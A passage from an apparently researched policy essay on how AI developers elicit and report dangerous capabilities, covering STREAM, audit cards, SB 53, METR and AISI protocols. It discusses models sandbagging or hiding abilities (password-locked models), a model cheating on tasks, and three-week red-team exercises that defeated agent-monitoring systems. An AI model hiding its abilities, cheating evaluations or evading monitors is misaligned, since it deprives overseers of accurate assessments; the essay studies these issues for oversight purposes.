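These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. But all three came out before the STREAM standard, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. Nobody seems to have published a similar scoring of 2026 reports, so it is unclear whether STREAM has changed what developers disclose.

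In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that three of eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had reported elicitation methods for their main models. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, found that five of nine had done so, with Meta and xAI joining the original three. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and the newly added Mistral had reported none.

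That is progress, although xAI made very little. The index credits it only with testing versions of its model without safeguards. Meta improved much more, going from no description to some of the most specific figures in the index.

| Developer and model | Attempts in hacking tests | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per Cybench exercise; 5 per group of Firefox crashes | Extended reasoning off, but a tool for thinking between steps |
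| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 16 per capture-the-flag exercise, used to calculate pass@12 | Linux machine with hacking tools installed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Up to 30 per Cybench exercise, with up to 100 submitted answers | Linux machine on which the model could install more software |

Readers can use figures like these to begin comparing the companies' efforts. Anthropic left extended reasoning off, which would have looked like under-elicitation if Opus 4.7 had scored badly. But the model solved 96% of the Cybench exercises on a single attempt, so more effort could hardly have changed that result. Extra effort might have mattered more in the Firefox test, where Opus 4.7 did much worse than Claude Mythos Preview.

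The index also shows why an outsider should ask which mode of a model the developer tested. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly worse at hacking in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation to reason. If Google had assumed that Deep Think was stronger and tested only that mode, it would have underestimated the model's hacking ability. Google also changed the model after its last round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

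Google referred readers to its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for many details of how it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute gave Google credit for those details, but STREAM wouldn't, because it counts only what appears in a single document. The stricter rule is sensible here because a reader can't assume that a test of a new model used the same number of attempts as a test of the old one.

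Outside evaluators leave out important information too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a form to accompany any evaluation, whoever ran it. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

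Staufer and colleagues then examined 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outsiders. Only seven included any information about the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time, and none covered the subject thoroughly. The 13 reports without this information included some by METR, Apollo Research and AISI. These organisations have no model to sell, so omitting the information is weak evidence that a developer is hiding something. Most evaluators had also not been told to publish it, since only 2 of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks the researchers reviewed called for disclosure of access and resources.

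An audit card would add the most on staff time and conflicts of interest, where STREAM is weakest. STREAM is better on technical details, and it sets out what counts as an adequate answer. A developer could combine the two in its ordinary model report, since Staufer and colleagues don't require a separate document.

### Padding, secrecy and verification

Once readers judge tests by their reported effort, developers have a reason to inflate it. A company can run a thousand attempts with the same bad prompt, which costs money but reveals little about the model. It can also count meetings as elicitation work, or assign ten people who have never built a scaffold. Such padding is especially misleading on a graph of performance against effort, because wasted computation produces a flat line that looks like evidence of the model's limits.

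Testers can check a flat curve by running another model, already known to have the ability, with the same tools and budget. If that model also fails, the setup is probably at fault. Testers can also publish a sample of failed attempts so that readers can see whether the model ran out of approaches to try or the command line stopped responding.

Some details of a test are too dangerous to publish. A prompt that reliably gets a model past its safeguards would help criminals, and an effective scaffold would help both criminals and competitors. But these risks are a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts or the token limit. Knowing that a test stopped at 10 million tokens is very useful for judging how much effort went into it, and of little use to an attacker.

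For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving a full version to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. If the developer does this, STREAM doesn't penalise it for the missing details. Reed and colleagues recommend the same for elicitation, with the third party confirming that the work followed good practice. The third party's statement should specify what it checked, because confirming that a document exists is much easier than confirming that the elicitation was strong.

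Laws can support this arrangement. California lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Illinois law that requires audits from 2028 will give auditors unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes to comply. In its 2026 index, the institute found no mention of any of the nine companies commissioning an independent review of the safety evaluations for its main model.

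An attestation is more convincing if the evaluator can also publish its own account, because the developer then has less opportunity to quote only the reassuring findings. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, has published its own account for GPT-5.5 and plans to continue doing so when it would help transparency.

Staff time is hard to verify even with full access to the records. Computers automatically log tokens and attempts, but not how carefully a researcher read a transcript. One evaluator told Staufer and colleagues that time and other resources are often difficult to measure when an evaluation becomes chaotic. An auditor could still check calendars, code changes and when testers got the model. Those records would expose an invented eight-week project, but probably wouldn't show that testers who claimed 300 hours had worked only 200.

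A reporting standard also can't stop a company that is willing to lie. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a warning for the AI industry, but Volkswagen could have put false information in a detailed form. Outside engineers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Effort reports work best against bias in companies that might leave out unfavorable facts but are reluctant to make up false ones.

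### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Forcing companies to publish their test results can lead them to test less. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite explained why in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller doesn't know how good its product is but can find out by testing it, and buyers can't see whether the seller has tested it.

Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a product they know is good, 40 for one they know is bad, and 70 for one that is equally likely to be either. A test costs 5. (These numbers are invented.) If the seller may hide bad results, buyers will suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and found it bad, so they will offer only 40. The seller then earns 40 without a test. With a test, it is equally likely to earn 100 or 40, or 65 on average after paying for the test. So it tests, and buyers learn the truth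 even though no law requires disclosure.

Now suppose the law requires the seller to publish the result of any test it runs. If it publishes nothing, buyers can conclude that it ran no test, so they have no reason to suspect a hidden failure and will offer 70. The seller would get only 65 by testing, so it doesn't test.

In this example the lost test does no harm, because buyers would only have used the result to decide what to pay. But a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities and finds one can add safeguards. If a disclosure rule discourages that test, the danger goes unnoticed and the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

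AI developers can rarely skip testing entirely, but they can run a weak test and publish the low score. This satisfies a duty to disclose results but reveals almost nothing. If developers must also report how much effort they put into the test, readers can discount the score, much as the buyers in the example discount silence. Requiring a minimum amount of effort goes further, because developers can no longer choose to remain ignorant.

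Matthews and Postlewaite's argument depends on buyers penalizing sellers who don't disclose, so it shouldn't be read as a case for leaving disclosure to the market. People who use a chatbot to write emails may not care whether its developer tested it for bioweapons knowledge, and most of the potential victims of a biological attack aren't customers. DeepSeek and Mistral still have plenty of users, even though neither index that covered them listed any elicitation methods for them.

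Developers may also choose tests that reveal as little as possible. *Test Design*, a later paper on the same problem, finds that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. "Below the threshold" is a pass/fail result, so it doesn't show whether the model scored one point below or forty. The paper also finds that a public planner could make the market more efficient by raising the standard for a pass. For AI, that could mean accepting "below the threshold" only from tests that used a substantial budget.

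### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and to say how much it involved third-party evaluators. The section doesn't require the developer to report the number of attempts, the token budget or the staff time.

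SB 53 creates a limited duty to test, because a large developer must follow its own published safety framework, but the developer can promise as little elicitation in that framework as it likes. In February 2026, the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, in a dispute about safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the law basically requires companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. The EU's code of practice is stricter, requiring developers that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely attackers.

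SB 53 also forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. The wording doesn't distinguish between understating a danger and exaggerating it, so it appears to cover both. A developer could break the rule by claiming that its model can't help make a biological weapon, or by claiming without good evidence that its model could kill thousands of people.

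In practice the rule probably covers fewer exaggerated claims than understated ones. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk in terms of the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An inflated claim about how many software flaws a model can find may fall outside that definition unless the developer links it to a disaster. The law also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in a similar form, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

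A developer's good-faith statements are exempt if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran a weak test and believed the result might well have acted in good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether its confidence was reasonable, and records of effort could matter most for that decision. Fifty attempts with good tools would support a claim of safety much better than one attempt without tools. Similarly, a developer that claimed amateurs could use its model to cause harm would have trouble defending that claim if its records showed that experts had guided every successful attempt.

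According to the Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A fine of that size is unlikely to worry the largest developers much, though the publicity might. The rule could also lead companies to say less, because a claim to have "tested extensively" is harder for critics to check and prove false than a published token budget. Requiring specific effort figures would remove this advantage of being vague.

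Older laws against fraud and deceptive marketing apply to false statements about AI, including exaggerated ones. The law firm Cooley (2026) argues that the new AI statutes will make false statements easier to catch, because they create detailed compliance records that others can compare with what a company says in public. If a developer tells investors that its model is uniquely dangerous and tells a regulator that the risk is modest, it will have to explain the difference. Cooley also cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up from about 7 in 2023.

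## Standard protocols for elicitation

Reporting rules let outsiders see how much effort a developer put into elicitation, but they leave the amount of effort up to the developer. A standard protocol limits this discretion by settling some choices before anyone knows the result. It can fix the tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts, the scoring, the treatment of failed runs and the point at which testing stops.

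Fixing the number of runs would prevent the selective reruns described earlier. METR (2024) proposed a rule for reruns in an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks on their own. A developer that needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates reasonably consistent with its results. If that range includes the threshold, the developer must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. Each new round adds another chance that the model will appear safe by luck, so the developer must also correct for stopping early.

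A team can preregister its test by committing to a plan before collecting any data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this best practice. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Under this guidance, evaluators write and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a general protocol for AI evaluation, uses preregistration to make any later change of goals visible.

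A protocol that fixed every detail would produce bad tests, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. The International Network therefore recommends always scoring answers the same way, but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. For elicitation, this means standardizing the procedure for finding a good prompt but not the prompt itself.

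### METR's guidelines, step by step

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation, also from 2024, are an early example of such a procedure. METR wanted to estimate what moderate effort could get from a model without making testers do all of that work. It called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that different kinds of failure behaved as it expected.

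Testers begin with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, then put it in the best scaffold they have. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that scores highest. If the model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at simple things like using a tool in the right format, the setup probably needs more work.

Next, the testers run the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks. They read the failed attempts and sort them into three kinds.

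| Kind of failure | Example | What happens in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix would work on almost any task | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Testers repair it and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | The failure stands |
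| Trade-off: the fix helps here but might do harm on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Testers treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand |

When a model's habits cause a spurious failure, the model usually errs in the same direction each time, and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the error. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could fix that. If it underestimates some tasks and overestimates others, it probably lacks the ability to judge difficulty.

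The testers fix every spurious failure on the practice tasks. They keep working on other kinds of failure until they have dealt with all the major ones, or until they have dealt with the five most important and new ones keep appearing. They run the held-out test only after this, on tasks they have not used for tuning. They must still fix spurious failures here, but they can't keep working on the model's real weaknesses.

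Holding tasks back for the final evaluation makes the result less precise, because fewer tasks count towards the score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. If a team with 100 tasks keeps 25 for the final evaluation, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, compared with about 10 if it had scored all 100. A developer whose model scores near a threshold would need far more tasks.

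METR's rule on reruns is the one most clearly aimed at bias. Testers may have good reasons to exclude or repeat a run, but they should not do so to lower the total score. METR treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. A third party can then read the transcripts to check that every failed run has an explanation and that the guidelines allow that failure to count.

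Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do much better. They don't have to rule out a lucky discovery by someone who tries a hundred strategies. The declaration discourages a company from testing with a mediocre scaffold while keeping a better one for its products, because someone would have to sign a false statement. But a team that never looked for improvements could sign it honestly. METR suggests checking the declaration later by asking a second team to try to raise the score.

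### How the sorting can decide the result

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks and solves 10. Of the 10 failures, 4 are spurious, 4 are real and 2 are trade-offs.

| Treatment of the failures | Tasks counted as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stand | 10 | 50% |
| Spurious failures count as successes | 14 | 70% |
| Spurious failures and trade-offs count as successes | 16 | 80% |

If the danger threshold is 60%, the raw score puts the model below it and the other two scores put it above. METR's guidelines don't allow the raw score, because testers must account for spurious failures. But a developer could relabel three of the four spurious failures as real without altering any transcripts, which would leave the model credited with 11 tasks and a score of 55%. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, since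 a reminder in the scaffold could fix that. A tester under pressure could call the same behaviour poor judgement and count the failure as real.

Honest testers could also reach different results, because the guidelines offer them a choice of remedies. Counting the four spurious failures as successes gives 70%. If the testers instead repair the faults and rerun those tasks, the model may still fail some. With a 50% chance of solving each, it would solve two of the four on average, for a score of 60%, and would stay below the threshold about 31% of the time. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate a model's abilities if testers wrongly treat failures as spurious. A stricter protocol would name one remedy in advance and have people who don't know the threshold sort the failures.

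Twenty attempts are also too few to establish whether the success rate is below 60%. With 10 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, so under METR's rule on confidence intervals, even a developer that counted all ten failures could not claim a rate below 60%. To do so, it would need about 100 independent attempts with the same success rate, and more after correcting for early stopping. The rule discourages developers that want to reassure people from relying on small, noisy tests, which is a useful change from the usual incentive.

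Separating genuine successes from undeserved ones can matter even more than sorting failures. In 2026, METR found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. METR's 2024 guidelines covered undeserved failures much more extensively than undeserved successes.

### What METR has changed since

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's policy might look like under the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. METR says the draft doesn't represent what it would recommend in the absence of regulation, so the draft is only a partial guide to METR's views. The November version still cites the 2024 guidelines on elicitation. It puts more weight on fine-tuning, especially when users could fine-tune the model themselves or the model might be sandbagging, and adds separate tests for sandbagging.

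The 2025 framework also has a different stopping rule. In 2024 METR wanted a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a human to do the task. Under the new rule, testers run agents until their scores start to level off or the computation costs as much as a skilled human. For a task that takes an expert 20 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, the budget falls from at least $4,000 to at most $2,000. At the average price AISI paid for its long hacking attempts, $2,000 would still buy 10 billion tokens, and most models' scores would probably level off long before that.

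In its own evaluations, METR now relies partly on what developers tell it. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on test results, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about elicitation, training and expected abilities. METR says it had done the same for GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own agent software. The example framework lists questions that would help an outsider find a weak setup, though the tester usually has to take the developer's word for the answers. The questions include whether anyone spent at least a full working week on eliciting complex agent tasks, and whether the developer knows of abilities that appear only with a particular tool.

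METR's list of publications for 2026 includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as well as tests of new models. Reviews like these depend more on expert judgement than the 2024 protocol was supposed to. METR wanted the protocol's results to rely as little as possible on subjective decisions by a small group, but that is hard to achieve when the best models solve most of the prepared tasks.

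### The UK checklist and the EU's minimum

The UK's AISI wrote its 2025 elicitation checklist for its own researchers because elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. According to AISI, the checklist covers ordinary experimental practice, such as measuring a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test answers out of the material used for tuning. It also covers elicitation itself, including fixing glaring failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help.

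AISI's researchers also report the techniques that didn't work, to avoid repeating each other's experiments. These reports would also be useful for detecting bias. A developer that lists ten serious but unsuccessful attempts to raise a score has a much better case that the model has reached its limit than one that reports only its final setup. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms", which seems right, since a team could meet every requirement and still build a clumsy scaffold.

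The EU's code of practice, by contrast, applies to developers. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. It mentions fine-tuning, prompting, and adjusting the computation, scaffold and tools. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the relevant scenario. They must also at least match the conditions in which they expect customers to use it, including the tools in any planned product.

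The code defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors' tests are weak too. But the appendix gives no numbers, so a developer and a regulator could cite the same sentence and disagree about whether 10 million tokens is enough. The code also lets developers use less advanced methods if those conclusively rule out the risk. This saves money on obviously weak models, provided the cheaper test is conclusive.

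### What restrains a score that is too high

Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum level of effort but no maximum, though the code partly guards against over-elicitation elsewhere. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have external validity, which the International Network explains as whether test results carry over to real-world conditions. A result that depended on experts' help would fall short of that standard if the developer presented it as something an amateur could do. Other parts of the code are more one-sided. For example, Appendix 3.4 calls for engineers to look for software bugs and refusals, but mentions only that these can make a score artificially low, even though a bug can also give a model credit for a task it didn't do.

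METR's guidelines have more specific checks on high scores. Models should not be trained on solutions to the test tasks. If a model seems to have memorised a solution, testers should look for evidence, such as long passages copied word for word or a high score despite obvious confusion about the problem. They then exclude the task and recalculate the result. If they find a bug that makes a task too easy, they can fix the bug and rerun the task.

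Testers can't exclude a task just because the model did surprisingly well on it, and METR worries that a developer could lower a model's score by dismissing inconvenient successes. In the 20-task example, a developer whose model scored 70% could lower the score to 57% by excluding six of the 14 successes as memorised. METR's standard of evidence is a sensible protection against this, though it will probably leave some memorised answers in the score.

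None of these checks limits how much effort a developer can put into elicitation or what it can say about the result. The simplest remedy is to require two scores, one at the reference actor's budget and one at the highest budget tested. Regulators could use the higher score to decide on precautions, and the public could use the lower one to judge claims about what criminals can do today.

### Testing a protocol on hidden abilities

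Nobody knows the true limit of a new model's abilities, so it is hard to tell whether a protocol has found it. Researchers can instead test the protocol on a model they have trained to hide abilities they already know it has. They usually use a password-locked model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. In 2024, METR suggested running the whole evaluation on such a model but didn't make it a firm requirement.

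Suppose a model scores 60% on a hacking test with its password, and a team without the password then runs the protocol. A score of 57% would mean the team had recovered almost all of the model's ability, while 30% would mean the protocol had missed half of it. In that case, a low score from the same protocol on a new model would give little reassurance.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared techniques for recovering abilities that models hide. It tested them on password-locked models and on a new type of model whose hidden abilities are harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both types, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the new type's abilities. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the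 access to do it.

This is a good reason to distrust a protocol that relies on prompts alone, especially if its designers checked it only on multiple-choice questions. It also helps against a developer that has trained its model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying skill. But a protocol that defeats a password may not reveal abilities hidden in another way. It may also miss an ability nobody hid, if the model needs a better debugger and the testers don't provide one.

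Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate a model's abilities, because it can teach the model a skill it didn't have. Testers can check for this by applying the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model's score also rises from 10% to 40%, the fine-tuning probably taught the original model much of the skill it seemed to recover.

A developer's team might also try harder than usual if it knew it was testing a calibration model. An outside organisation could prevent this by mixing disguised calibration models with ordinary ones, so the team would have to treat any low score as possibly its own fault. This would be expensive, but it would measure effort and skill together, which logs of tokens or staff hours cannot do.

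### Objections to standard protocols

Companies may treat any minimum as all they need to do. A developer that would have spent three months on elicitation might stop after the required four weeks and announce that it had followed the standard. This loss has to be weighed against the gain from developers that would otherwise have spent only one week. The loss is smaller if the protocol includes a requirement that a developer can't meet by spending a fixed amount of time, such as METR's declaration that no easy improvement is known.

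Numbers in a protocol also go out of date. AISI explains that the performance of many hacking agents used to level off quickly, so a cap on tokens rarely changed the result. Since November 2025, leading models have been able to use budgets 10 to 50 times larger productively. A developer could have kept its old limit since then and defended it as standard practice.

Setting the budget by what the reference actor can afford would partly solve this. If a protocol assumes that a criminal can spend $1,000 per target, the number of tokens used in testing rises as prices fall. Someone still has to choose the dollar amount, and a developer would prefer a low figure. But outsiders can debate an attacker's budget without knowing anything about the model, and can settle it before the developer has a result to protect.

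Other parts of a protocol need regular revision. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases and continuous guidance from the EU's AI Office in between. AI capabilities can change a lot in two years. In 2024, METR suggested GPT-4 as a reference model for checking the procedure, and thought a model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if it scored below one hour on METR's scale of task length. By June 2026, METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, on a later version of the measure.

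METR warned, however, that developers who update a test because a model has crossed a threshold will be under intense pressure to design a new one that gives the result they want. Revising tests on a fixed schedule would help. Running the old and new versions on the same models would also help, because outsiders could see whether the revision lowered the scores.

Developers also help write the standards. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that it reflects experience of working with leading American AI organisations. NIST invited comments but did not plan to publish them, so outsiders may not find out which changes the companies requested. In October, AISI said it would work with industry and others on technical best practice for developers.

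Developers should help write the standards, since they know more than anyone about getting good results from their models. Their influence is most likely to show in what a standard leaves vague. Large developers might also favour a costly protocol that smaller rivals couldn't afford. METR's 2024 design called for a few million dollars and about a month of work, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model but would hurt a startup. The example framework allows simpler elicitation for models far behind the leaders, judged by measured abilities or training computation. Training computation is the safer criterion, because a developer can't reduce it by testing badly.

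Developers can also learn from a published protocol what the test will be. They can then train a model to do well or badly on known tasks. Secret tasks reduce this problem, which is why METR keeps part of its collection private. NIST is trying a similar approach in a general testing programme, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on unseen data in a sealed environment. But a developer that knows the time limit, the tools and the stopping rule could still tune its model to those.

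The best answer to this objection is an open-ended round by a second team, which would also address much of the worry about minimums. After the standard test, the second team would get the transcripts, a budget matching the reference actor's and freedom to try any method. If it raised the score by more than an agreed margin, the developer would have to accept the higher score or repeat its own test. The Google researchers' retest of Meta's buffer overflow exercise worked much like this.

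Similar exercises have found new weaknesses in AI companies' internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises succeeded. A second elicitation team could still miss a better method, particularly if it had only a few days. If it found one, the next version of the protocol could require everyone to use it.
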